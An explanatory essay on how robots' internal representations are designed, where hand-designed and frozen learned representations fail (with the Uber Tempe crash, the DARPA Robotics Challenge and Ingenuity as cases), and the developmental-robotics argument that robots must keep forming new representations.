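# Fixed internal representations in robots and the case for continued self-directed development

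## What a robot's internal representation is and who decides it

A robot's internal representation is the set of variables, categories, maps and models it uses to describe its world, its body and its task when it chooses actions. A camera delivers only a grid of colour values and a motor encoder only an angle, so the robot needs a representation to recognise a kitchen, a cup or an arm about to hit a shelf. *A Survey of Knowledge Representation in Service Robotics* (Paulius and Sun, 2018) describes the role of a representation as giving meaning to a robot's inputs.

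For most robots, people decide the internal representation before the robot starts working. They either write it themselves or choose the data from which a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers) forms it. Some researchers believe that this cannot be enough and that robots must keep developing representations of their own. To judge whether they are right, we first need to know exactly what is decided in advance and who decides it.

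### From sensor readings to movement

A wheeled household robot with one arm might be asked to bring a cup from the kitchen to the sofa. A laser scanner measures the distance to nearby surfaces, and the software finds the robot's position by comparing these distances with a stored map. The map is typically a grid in which each cell stores the probability that something solid occupies it. This map leaves out a great deal, including whether a surface is wet, slippery or fragile.

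An object detector processes the camera image and, in the simplest case, picks labels from a fixed list such as cup, plate, chair and person. Rules can assign labels to rooms. Paulius and Sun give an example in Prolog, a logic programming language, that defines a kitchen as a room with a fridge and a stove, and a bathroom as a room with a toilet and a sink. These rules would fail to recognize a kitchen whose fridge stands in the hallway.

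To reach the cup, the robot needs a model of its own body: the length of each arm segment, the range of each joint and the weight of the gripper. The software uses this model to calculate the joint angles that will bring the gripper to the handle. It then picks from a list of possible actions (drive to a point, open the gripper, close it, lift, put down) and checks the result against a goal, such as "cup upright, within reach of the sofa".

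Someone chooses the robot's map, object categories, body model, action list and goal, and its movement depends on all of them together. If the detector labels a cup as a bowl, the arm performs the grasp for bowls. Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues (2024) note in *An Internal Model Principle For Robots* that designers frequently assume that the environment has a certain structure and that sensor data reflect it in a predefined way. That assumption gives the robot's internal symbols their meaning to the designer. Inside the robot, "cup" is just a list entry that triggers a particular grasp.

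### The Markov decision process

Engineers often write the whole decision problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward for each such step. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and solving the MDP means finding a policy with the highest expected total reward.

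The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue and recharge the robot, which gives a reward of −3.

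| Charge now | Action | Charge next | Probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high | $\alpha$ | $r_{search}$ |
| high | search | low | $1-\alpha$ | $r_{search}$ |
| low | search | low | $\beta$ | $r_{search}$ |
| low | search | high, after a rescue | $1-\beta$ | −3 |
| high | wait | high | 1 | $r_{wait}$ |
| low | wait | low | 1 | $r_{wait}$ |
| low | recharge | high | 1 | 0 |

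If a search brings in 2 cans on average and waiting brings in 1, searching on a low battery has an expected immediate reward of $2\beta - 3(1-\beta) = 5\beta - 3$. This exceeds the reward for waiting only if $\beta$ is above 0.8. (A full solution also counts the rewards of later steps.) The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are parameters, which means their values can change while the variables and categories around them stay the same. A learning robot can start with a bad guess for $\beta$ and correct it by counting how often a search on a low battery ends in a rescue.

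Before the robot's first search, somebody decided that charge has two levels, that charge is all the robot needs to consider, and that the robot can do three things. No amount of counting will change these choices, which set the table's first three column headings and the entries allowed under them. The chapter covers "learning how to behave once the representations have been selected" and describes the selection itself as "more art than science". Doncieux, Filliat and colleagues (2018) likewise observe in *Open-Ended Learning* that in robotics generally, a human designer defines the states and actions with a particular task in mind.

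The designer must also ensure that the state includes everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. This requirement is the Markov property of an MDP, and the chapter treats it as a restriction on the state, not on the world. If carpet drains the battery faster than tile, and the robot stays on one type of floor for several searches, battery charge alone doesn't meet the requirement, and the designer should have included the floor type in the state.

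There is an exception to the claim that everything must be fixed beforehand, though I think a fairly narrow one would be the wrong phrase for

 it, since whole families of algorithms start without a full list of states. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, describe one, RMAX, which adds states as the robot reaches them. RMAX still needs the complete list of actions, and a new state has to differ from the old ones in something the robot already records. The action list is a real constraint on complicated bodies. Halpern and colleagues point to humanoid robots with more than 20 independently moving joints, for which designers can program walking on a level surface but not every movement that uneven rocks might call for. For MDPs that describe each state by several variables, Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*,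 found only one earlier learning method that did not presuppose the full set of variables and actions.

### Estimates, parameters and representations

People use "learned" and "adapted" for quite different kinds of change in a robot. The robot's estimate of its present situation changes fastest. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) uses the example of an office robot that can tell whether mail is waiting only when it is in the mail room. Until it gets there, it acts on a probability. When it arrives, it sharply raises or lowers that probability, but the variable "mail waiting" was already part of its representation.

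Correcting $\beta$ after a run of rescues is a slower change, and it outlasts the situation that prompted it. But the robot still describes the office by battery charge alone. Adding floor type as a variable, or a third level of charge, changes the representation itself. Smith, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2020), in *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning*, give the example of an agent whose model starts with hammers and screwdrivers as the only tools and later adds wrenches. According to Innes and Lascarides, most learning refines beliefs within a fixed set of hypotheses, whereas discovering an unsuspected factor enlarges that set.

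The line between adjusting parameters and acquiring concepts is less sharp in practice. Smith and colleagues gave their simulated agent spare "slots" for concepts, up to a preset limit, so it acquires a concept by adjusting the numbers attached to an empty slot. Neural networks raise the same difficulty on a much larger scale, because everything they learn is a change in their weights, which are parameters. A more useful test is whether the robot can afterwards give different descriptions of two situations it used to describe identically. Filling an empty slot passes this test, unlike finding a better value of $\beta$.

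### Learned representations and vision-language-action models

An engineer chooses the variables and categories in a hand-designed representation. A learned representation forms during training on data, typically in the inner layers of a neural network, and nobody writes its categories down. The most prominent current example is in the vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements.

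Training starts from a network that has already learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures. People then steer robots by remote control through many tasks while a computer records the camera images, the movements and an instruction such as "fold the towel". From these recordings, the model learns to predict the actions given the current images and the instruction (*LA4VLA*, 2026). Whenever the prediction differs from what the human operator did, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Kadam and Parsa report in *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) that one such model, $\pi_0$, used about 10,000 hours of robot data. Developers usually then train the model more briefly on the particular robot and task, and several projects used about 50 demonstrations for this step.

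The developers then freeze the model by saving its weights, which no longer change once the robot is in use. The model repeatedly receives an observation $o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t]$, consisting of images, an instruction and the robot's joint positions, and returns a short series of movements $A_t = [a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) defines the learned representation as the latent encoding, in effect a long list of numbers, that the pretrained network produces from these inputs. A further component, the action head, computes the movements from it. Kadam and Parsa report that most VLA models use only current observations. If such a model is frozen, a failed grasp one day has no influence on its attempts the next day.

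Engineers still decide much about a robot's internal representation by choosing the cameras, the demonstrations and the format of the actions. In version N1.7 of its GR00T model, for instance, NVIDIA expanded the format for the robot's state and actions from 29 dimensions to 132.

Whether a representation is hand-designed or learned is a separate matter from whether it is frozen or still learning, and all four combinations exist:

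- The Prolog room rules are hand-designed and frozen. Nothing the robot encounters will alter what counts as a kitchen.
- The can-collecting robot has a hand-designed representation and is still learning. Its estimate of $\beta$ keeps moving, while the two charge levels and three actions stay put.
- The robot arm in *VLaRL* (2026) runs on learned, frozen models. Researchers recorded 32 demonstrations per task, trained a VLA model on them, added a second network to correct its movements, and let neither change during use.
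- The VLA model $\pi^*_{0.6}$ is learned and still learning. Its training draws on the robot's own attempts at folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes, alongside demonstrations and corrections from human experts. On the hardest of these tasks, Kadam and Parsa report, this more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate.

When people call a robot's representation fixed, they mean the first or third category. Most VLA models belong to the third. *Weights or Skills?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) compares robot-learning systems and lists RT-2, OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and seven other models of this general type as not improving from their own experience. Some robots fit more than one category. The paper also describes systems in which a language model writes control programs, tests them and stores the ones that work, so the collection of skills grows without any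 change to the weights. In this literature, "frozen" can also describe parts of a network that developers hold constant during training while they adjust the rest. Here it always refers to the robot in use.

### What the designers foresaw

The design envelope of a robot is the range of conditions for which people designed, trained and tested it. For the household robot, that might be level floors, lit rooms and objects of up to a kilogram. An unforeseen situation is one outside this range. People can read the variables in a hand-designed representation and see what they leave out. The envelope of a learned model is harder to determine because much of it is implicit in the training data.

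Distribution shift is a difference between the statistics of the training data and those of the situations the robot meets in use. If all the demonstrations took place in daylight and the family wants its tidying done in the evening, the images have shifted. Shift comes in degrees, and some of it is harmless, as when a home has more mugs than the training kitchens did. It can also be deliberate. *VLaRL* used rectangular blocks in training for a pushing task and then tested the robot on stars and triangles, which were new to the model but which the researchers had foreseen. A robot that runs only on hand-written rules has no training data, so distribution shift doesn't apply to it, but it can still meet a situation that nobody thought of.

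Svetlova and van Elst (2014), in *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics*, distinguish two kinds of ignorance. In the first, a decision maker has a complete list of possible events but does not know which one will occur. Probability theory handles this well because it assigns a probability to every event on the list, however unlikely. In the second, an event is missing from the list, so it has no probability, and better estimates for the listed events will not supply one.

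The can-collecting robot's table includes some rare events and omits others. A flat battery after a search on low charge may be very rare, but it has a row in the table, with a probability and a penalty. Now suppose that a damaged cell drains a full battery in a single search. The table has no row for this, because the designer assumed that a search on high charge always finishes safely. The robot would still receive the penalty of 3, and a learning robot could come to avoid searching on high charge, which may even be sensible. But it could not distinguish a damaged battery from a sound one, so after a repair it would keep avoiding these searches until it had enough new experience, if it ever searched on high charge again.

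Designers can reduce the problem by adding a catch-all category such as "unknown object", which lets a robot register that something is not on its list and perhaps stop or call for help. Halpern and colleagues do something similar for actions by adding a special "explore" action for a decision maker that recognizes there may be actions it has not yet discovered. A catch-all category doesn't describe what falls into it, so a sleeping cat and a spilled drink would get the same label.

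Old records may not help either, even after someone identifies the missing factor. In the learning problem of *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018), an agent that discovers a factor it had been unaware of cannot perceive its past trials again. A robot could check its past trials for carpets if it had kept the raw camera footage, but not if it had logged only "charge low, searched, rescued".

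## How representations designed by hand fail

A household robot that brings a cup to the sofa relies on a map, a list of objects and a model of its own arm, all written by engineers. Representations like these can fail in four ways, and each needs a different repair.

One way a representation designed by hand can fail is by lacking a category for something that makes a difference. If the object list contains cups but no candles, the robot labels a candle burning in a glass as a cup, and its arm carries it under a shelf that the flame could set on fire.

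A hidden assumption is a claim about the world that the software relies on but that none of its variables represents. For example, grasping software may rely on cups being rigid. When a paper cup buckles, the robot can record a failed grasp but not the reason, and it will probably try the same grasp again. The assumption is hidden from the robot whether or not the designers knew that paper cups would be a problem.

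State aliasing occurs when two situations that need different actions look identical in the robot's representation. A full cup and an empty one can have the same label, size and position, yet only the full one has to be kept level when the robot carries it. A model of the body or the world can also go out of date. A map may show an armchair where it stood last month, or a model of the gripper may not account for rubber pads that have worn thin and can't hold what they used to.

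Missing categories, hidden assumptions and aliasing tend to occur together. If a designer assumes that everything cup-shaped is a cup, the robot has no category for a cup-shaped candle and describes it the same way as a drink. An out-of-date model is a milder problem, because its variables are still the right ones and the robot only has to measure them again. This lets the robot keep adapting without forming any new representation. The case for new representations therefore has to rest on failures that persist however well the robot retunes the numbers it already has.

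### A wall and a curtain

Suppose a cleaning robot's map has only two labels for the space ahead, "free" and "blocked", and its range sensor measures only distance. A wall and a curtain at half a metre give the same reading, so the robot maps both as "blocked". But it should turn at the wall and push through the curtain to clean the floor behind it.

In the building where the engineers test the robot, 20 of every 100 such encounters are with curtains and 80 are with walls. Turning every time would be wrong in 20 of them and pushing every time would be wrong in 80, so the engineers program the robot to turn. The robot then moves to a building where 60 of every 100 such encounters are with curtains, so the same rule is wrong 60 times.

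| Rule | Errors per 100, first building (20 curtains) | Errors per 100, second building (60 curtains) |
|---|---|---|
| Always turn | 20 | 60 |
| Always push | 80 | 40 |
| Toss a fair coin | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| Push gently, then decide | 0 | 0 |

Retuning helps up to a point. A robot that counts its mistakes could find that curtains are now in the majority and switch to pushing, which brings the errors down from 60 to 40. Mixing the two actions doesn't help. If the robot pushes with probability $q$ and meets $c$ curtains in 100 encounters, the expected number of errors is

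$$c(1-q) + (100-c)q = c + (100-2c)q.$$

This is linear in $q$, so no mixture beats the better of $q=0$ (always turn) and $q=1$ (always push). The lowest achievable figure is the smaller of $c$ and $100-c$. Even 40 makes retuning look better than it is, because it counts all errors alike. If ramming a wall does ten times as much harm as missing the floor behind a curtain, always pushing does 400 units of harm in the second building and always turning does 60. The robot should then keep turning, so retuning gains nothing.

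Suppose the robot now creeps forward at each "blocked" patch until it touches the surface, pushes gently, and records whether the surface gives way. Its representation then includes this distinction, so it can turn at surfaces that stay put and push through those that yield, and its errors can fall to zero in both buildings. A test that is wrong one time in twenty would leave about 5 errors in 100. The test takes extra time at every wall and requires a way to feel contact, such as a bumper switch.

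The limit of 40 comes from the state description, so more data or a better learning algorithm wouldn't remove it. A policy treats two situations that share a state the same way, so if they need different actions, it will go wrong in at least one of them. To distinguish them, the description has to include something more, such as a reading from another sensor, the result of an action or a memory of the past. The cleaning robot could, for instance, remember that the blocked patch by the bay window is a curtain, but that knowledge would be useless in the next building, where "gives way" would still apply.

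Aliasing in the looser sense, where different things share a description, is not a defect. The map also groups walls with bookcases, as it should, because the robot has to turn at both. Any useful representation discards differences, and its designer has to guess which ones won't matter. The improved representation still relies on such a guess, which would be wrong for a curtain across the top of a staircase, since that also gives way when pushed gently.

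### Grass, steel rods and hospital curtains

In *Some Basic Principles of Developmental Robotics*, Stoytchev (2009) complained that after almost 30 years of mobile robots, most designers still equated an obstacle with a short reading from a proximity sensor. As a result, outdoor robots using laser range finders could not tell grass from steel rods. Stoytchev proposed having the robot drive slowly into the object to see whether it moves.

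The code contains a hidden assumption that a short sensor reading means an obstacle. Because of this assumption, the robot confuses grass with steel, which is a case of aliasing. The robot cannot find the mistake because the assumption is not written in a form it can test. When the assumption fails, the programmers have to repair the code. Stoytchev concludes that a robot should hold only knowledge it can verify for itself.

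Treating everything as solid is still a sensible design choice when the sensor can't tell grass from steel, because mistaking grass for steel leads to a detour, while the opposite mistake leads to a collision. Indoors, among walls and furniture, the assumption will rarely be wrong.

The assumption that a robot can't pass through anything its sensors detect is wrong in a hospital ward, where curtains hang around the beds. In *Interactive Navigation in Environments with Traversable Obstacles Using Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2023) worked with a four-legged robot that might deliver medicine there. Its lidar, which measures distances with laser light, registered a curtain as an obstacle like any other, so the planner found no path to the bed.

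The researchers added one attribute to the map, "traversable". A person tells the robot, for example, to go through the curtain and watch out for the chair. A language model (GPT-3.5) turns this into "curtain, 1" and "chair, 0", and an image model finds both objects in the camera picture. Laser points on the curtain get the value 0, which means free space, and all other points get 254, which means the robot must never go there. Where the curtain and chair overlap in the picture, the points keep the value 254 for safety. A standard path-search algorithm then uses the new map to find a way through the curtain.

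The search algorithm needed only a better description to work on, and the robot had no part in forming it. Zhang and colleagues chose the attribute, and the person giving the instruction decided which objects had it. So a robot that needs a new representation may not have to create it itself.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own driving software, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows almost second by second how the software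 represented the woman.

The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or other, and the label affected the path it predicted for that object. For instance, it assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane had the goal of driving along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and assumed the object would stay where it was. The software also used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded them whenever the label changed.

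| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
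| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, collision imminent |

She was walking across the road throughout. The software had no category for a pedestrian who intends to cross away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her crossing from her speed if it had kept labelling her a pedestrian, but it never gave her that label. The rule about earlier positions implicitly treated an object with a new label as a new object. This caused aliasing. Just after most of the label changes, the software gave a woman walking towards the car's lane the same description as a box standing in the road, "stationary, not in the way". No braking rule that used only this description could have handled both correctly.

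The car could have stopped in time if the software had predicted her path correctly 2.5 seconds before impact, when it instead predicted that she would cycle along the next lane. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within these limits, stopping from 45 miles per hour takes roughly 42 metres, which the car covers in about 2.1 seconds at that speed. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to stop. The software then held back its braking for one second. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber had introduced this pause because it feared false alarms and unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. After the pause, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

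The NTSB nevertheless named a different probable cause, the operator's failure to watch the road. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash. The NTSB also blamed Uber's safety management. About five months earlier, the company had switched from two operators per test car to one. It rarely reviewed recordings from the cameras facing the operators, although it had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving, partly because the two sets of radars interfered with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 variants of the pedestrian's path, its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10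 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

Faulty sensors are the least convincing of the rival explanations, since the radar detected the woman from about 350 feet away and the system reported no sensor failures during the trip. Poor recognition is more plausible. A person pushing a bicycle is hard to classify, and a steady, correct "pedestrian" label might have been enough to prevent the crash even with the old categories. The NTSB mentions that such systems rely on machine learning, so a trained network may have assigned the labels, but people wrote the list of labels and the rules attached to them.

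The flaws in the representation explain why the car did not respond to her for more than four seconds after detecting her. They led to her death only because the operator was distracted and had no colleague in the car, and the Volvo's own automatic braking was disabled. The NTSB considered functional limitations normal in a system under development, but faulted Uber for not having enough safeguards against them.

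The Uber case is weak evidence that designers cannot foresee what a robot will meet. People at Uber knew that pedestrians cross outside crosswalks, but the software did not account for it. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and their training covered this, using motorised dummies on a closed course. The test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

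Engineers also repaired the software, adding crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal, keeping an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and removing the one-second pause. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The simulation tested all the changes together, so we cannot tell from it which mattered most. Keeping the earlier positions would at least have let the software track her sideways movement however it labelled her.

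### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held a competition for disaster-response robots that ended in 2015. According to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*, 23 teams competed in the finals. Their robots had an hour for eight tasks, including driving a car, going through a door, using a drill and climbing stairs. The robots carried their own power and had only a degraded link to their operators for much of the time. Ten teams scored more than half the points, but most people saw videos of robots falling over.

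In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' own explanations of what happened. Small differences disrupted behaviours that had worked well in practice runs. KAIST, the winning team, had problems with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. AIST-NEDO's robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 centimetres and fell as it came off the rough terrain. Atkeson's team had set several parameters on a replica of the course and had to change them at the event, perhaps because the robot was running on a battery for the first time.

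Most of this calls for better measurement rather than new concepts, as with a robot that needs to measure its drill bit. But Atkeson and colleagues also list the errors they have met in models of simple robots with rigid parts and hinge-like joints. Some are wrong values, such as an incorrect limb mass. Others come from influences for which a simple model has no variable: humidity, parts that bend, materials that age, and friction that varies with leaking oil, dust and dirt. Heat was one such influence that mattered in the contest. The forearm motors of Atlas, a humanoid that several teams used, overheated and shut down, and Atkeson's team came to believe it could have prevented this by planning for temperature as well as movement.

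No team's robot steadied itself by holding the stair railing, leaning on a wall or gripping the door frame. "Even drunk people are smart enough to use nearby supports," Atkeson and colleagues write. They explain that programmers avoid contacts in their models, and then in reality, because every new contact with the world changes the structure of the equations a controller has to solve. Hardware also contributed. One team kept its robot off the handrail because the wrist sensors were faulty and the arms were too stiff to control by force.

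Splitting the work between two models caused a further difficulty. A planner used a simplified model of the robot to plan far ahead, while a controller used a detailed model to handle the next instant. If something went wrong in details that the simplified model left out, the planner had no basis for choosing a different plan.

Operator errors, software bugs and hardware failures all caused problems in the contest, so the falls can't be blamed solely on hand-designed representations. All of the top six teams had major operator errors that led to a fall, a long delay, a reset or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues had thought before the contest that the robots were the problem, but came to believe that the operators were. Three teams had software bugs that extensive testing had missed. Atlas robots ran for hours or at most days between hardware failures, and Atkeson's team had to devise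 ways around broken parts because its robot could not adapt to damage on its own. Nobody counted the failures by cause, so the share due to the representations is unknown.

Some of the operators' errors, unlike the bugs and broken forearms, may be indirect failures of representation. The operators usually located objects for the robot by marking regions in camera images and laser scans, which supplied a part of the description that its software could not produce. Atkeson and colleagues say that the teams made up for weak perception by relying too much on the operator.

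The robots' plans were also narrow partly by choice. The teams knew most of the tasks in advance, down to the type of valve and the model of car, and most teams wrote only one plan for each task. With more time, they could have written more. It is less certain that more testing would have helped. Atkeson and colleagues doubt that more simulation would have made much difference. They have the same doubt about formal verification, which proves mathematically that software meets a specification, because the assumptions behind such proofs seldom cover what goes wrong in the real world. They raise the possibility of vastly more testing in varied real environments, which would be hugely expensive.

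### Where hand-designed models hold up

Hand-designed software was a large part of the reason Atkeson's robot did not fall at the finals. In *No Falls, No Resets*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues describe a controller that detects a potential catastrophe, stops the robot and lets a remote human intervene. The detector used the capture point, roughly where the robot would have to step to come to rest, corrected for the estimated forces between the robot and its surroundings. When the robot nearly pushed itself over during the drill task, the software froze it and the operator brought it back into balance.

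Whatever pushes a robot off balance, whether a door frame or its own arm, has to act through forces, so a few variables from mechanics let the detector cover causes that nobody had listed, such as a drill pressed too hard. Choosing the variables still took skill. Atkeson and colleagues found that the robot's centre of mass usually gave the warning too late, because it leaves out velocity, and that the centre of pressure under the feet gave too many false alarms.

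Constant feedback can also make up for a crude model. In *Towards Cognitive Robotics*, Lee, Nehmzow and Rodrigues (2012) call the robots of the last century brittle because they failed at simple tasks that departed even slightly from the specification. Yet their own wall-following robot copes with variations that its program leaves out. The program keeps the robot at a constant distance from the wall, but has no variables for the slight variations in friction and materials that prevent it from ever taking quite the same path twice. The robot still follows the wall because it keeps measuring the distance and correcting the error. A walking robot that misjudges the position of the ground by 4 centimetres does not have as much time to correct its error.

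Lee and colleagues also used feedback for food handling, where no two slices of tomato are alike. They showed a robot arm an example of the sandwich at each stage of assembly, and the arm acted to remove the difference between the sandwich in front of it and the example of the next stage. The method did not require the size or shape of the items in advance. The designers had chosen a description, "difference from the example", that still applies when the items vary.

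In other cases, the surroundings keep a hand-designed model accurate. Uber's software engaged only on routes the company had already mapped, and it continually compared sensor readings with the map to confirm the car's position. Road markings, kerbs and buildings change slowly and people can survey them again, so the map suited them far better than the four labels did a person with a bicycle. Operators can also keep a robot within conditions its designers understood, by choice or because the law requires it.

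Some hand-designed systems last well beyond the conditions they were designed for. NASA built the Mars helicopter Ingenuity for up to five flights in 30 days, and it made 72 over almost three years. Its navigation software estimated velocity by tracking visual features on the ground, and was designed for flat, pebbly terrain. On its last flight, in January 2024, the helicopter was above steep, almost featureless sand ripples, and about 20 seconds after take-off the software could no longer find enough features to track. According to NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the helicopter most likely came down with too much sideways speed, hit a slope and snapped its rotor blades. A variable for ground texture might have provided a reason not to fly there, although it would not have given the camera anything to track.

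## The argument that robots must keep developing their own representations

Around 2000, researchers in the new field of developmental robotics began to argue that engineers should stop designing a robot's representation and let the robot develop one, much as a child does. Put together from several of their papers, the argument runs:

1. Designers cannot list in advance all the situations a robot will meet.
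2. A fixed representation cannot express every distinction that these situations will require.
3. Retuning a representation's parameters cannot supply a distinction it lacks.
4. People cannot repair each robot's representation in time.
5. Therefore the robot must form new representations itself.

The argument's most modest claim is that a robot must keep adapting. Of the argument's premises, this claim needs only those about foresight and repair. If designers can't foresee every floor a cleaning robot will drive on, and nobody measures the new ones, some of the robot's preset values will be wrong for its building and it will have to correct them. This also assumes that no fixed setting works well enough everywhere, which is false for some robots, such as one that follows a wall by constant feedback. The robot could make these corrections with the variables it had when it left the factory.

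The claim that a robot must form new representations depends on all four premises. Some unforeseen situations must require distinctions the robot lacks, as the curtain did for the robot whose only categories were "free" and "blocked", and the robot must be unable to get those distinctions through retuning or from an engineer.

Even together, the four premises don't show that the robot must direct this process itself. A robot could form new categories from exercises that a teacher picks for it, as a pupil learns arithmetic from a textbook. The argument for self-direction also needs the premise that nobody else can choose the experiences the robot learns from.

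### Building a robot without knowing its task

*Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals* (Weng, McClelland and colleagues, 2001) contrasts two ways of making a robot. In manual development, an engineer starts with a task, designs a representation for it, then writes and runs a program that uses the representation. The program may use sensor data to adjust its parameters, which the paper calls machine learning, but the machine still "cannot do anything beyond the predesigned representation".

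In autonomous development, the engineer designs a body suited to the robot's working environment, such as land or water, and a developmental program. This program is a learning procedure not tied to any task. The robot starts running it at "birth", and people raise the robot by interacting with it. The programmer doesn't know what jobs the robot's future owners will teach it, so the program has to generate representations for tasks the programmer didn't foresee.

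Weng and Zhang, in *Developmental Robots*, express the contrast in two formulas. For a robot built by hand,

$$A = H(E_c, T).$$

Here $A$ is the finished robot, or agent, and $H$ is the human developer, treated as a function that turns a specification into an agent. The specification consists of the conditions $E_c$ in which the robot will operate and the task $T$ it is to perform. For a developing robot,

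$$A(0) = H(E_c).$$

The specification no longer includes a task. The agent now depends on time, because the developer is responsible only for its state at birth, $A(0)$, and experience changes it from then on.

The second formula still includes $E_c$, however. Someone has to foresee whether the robot will operate on land or under water, so a developing robot also has a design envelope, though perhaps a much wider one. The formula also describes any robot built without a task in mind, including one that never learns. It defines the goal of the research, but the premises have to justify pursuing that goal.

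### How much designers can foresee

Stoytchev defends the first premise with the example of a household robot. No designer can predict how many different objects it will encounter over its service life, or all the contexts in which people will use them.

Designers surely can't list every situation a robot will meet, but that may not matter much. A designer doesn't need a list of objects to write a rule such as "grip just hard enough to stop it slipping", which covers mugs and toys that nobody has invented yet. The incomplete list causes trouble only when a situation the designer didn't foresee also requires a distinction the designer didn't include.

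Animals show how much a designer can build into a robot without listing the places it will encounter. Newly hatched chicks peck for food, and a newborn deer can find a nipple and run with the herd within hours. These abilities are inherited, though the hillsides where each deer will run are not specified in advance. Biologists call such species precocial, and call species whose young are born helpless, including humans and hunting mammals, altricial. In *The Altricial-Precocial Spectrum for Robots* (2005), Sloman and Chappell, a computer scientist and a biologist, criticised the idea that a robot should start with little more than a powerful general learning mechanism, and cited Weng's work as an example of that approach.

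Sloman and Chappell list the conditions that favour built-in skills. An animal may have no opportunity to learn, like a young blackcap (a small songbird) that migrates alone for the first time. Mistakes may be fatal, as when a salmon fails to recognise a predator. Or the animal may have no time to learn, like a wildebeest calf that has to keep up with its herd. Learning has the advantage where the environment is unpredictable or new to the species, because natural selection has no consistent pattern to act on.

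They apply the same reasoning to machines. Flight control, where the task is fairly static and a mistake during learning could be disastrous, calls for built-in skills with some self-calibration. Robots that care for elderly people need to learn, because their tasks vary widely and they can't keep going back for reprogramming.

The premise holds for only some robots, so the argument supports its conclusion only for those robots. Even the care robot is a less clear case than Sloman and Chappell suggest. Learning would help it cope with an unpredictable home, but it could also drop a frail person, which is a reason to rely on skills that engineers have built in and tested.

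### Whether one representation could serve for everything

Doncieux and colleagues turn the second premise into an explicit assumption about Markov decision processes. They assume that no single state and action space can *efficiently* represent all the decisions an open-ended learner will face. For each task $k$, which the robot knows only through the rewards $r_k(t)$ it receives, it has to build a separate decision process

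$$M_k = \langle S_k, A_k, p_k, R_k \rangle$$

with its own states, actions, transition probabilities and reward function.

Without the word "efficiently", the assumption would be false. A robot could treat every possible camera image as a state, and this fixed representation would express every distinction the camera can deliver. But even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, can take about $10^{24082}$ forms. The robot would almost never see the same state twice, so what it learned in one state would be of no use in the next. Doncieux and colleagues let their robot start from raw sensor values, such as pixels, and motor commands, and then look for a better representation. In their account, a good state contains everything needed to choose an action, has few dimensions and lets the robot apply what it has learned to similar states it hasn't met.

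Their second assumption is that the robot must build these decision processes "on-the-fly", while it is in use. This doesn't follow from the first assumption alone, because engineers could write twenty representations for twenty tasks and let the robot switch between them. It also depends on the premise that nobody knows the tasks beforehand.

A single representation rich enough for all tasks, the obvious alternative to developing new ones, could have too many states for a robot to learn from. Doncieux and colleagues mention this option, a single generic state and action space, but choose separate representations without arguing against it. Suppose there are twenty tasks, each depending on three yes-or-no features that no other task shares. Twenty separate representations need 8 states each, or 160 in all. One representation that records all 60 features has $2^{60}$ states, more than a billion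 billion, so a robot that had to learn the right action separately for each state would never finish.

The computer scientist Sutton (2001) discusses CYC, a huge database of everyday knowledge that was an attempt to write a general representation by hand. Such projects need everyone who enters facts to use the same categories and mean the same things by them. Sutton thought the search for universal categories had failed so far, because far more cases seemed to fall outside them than within them.

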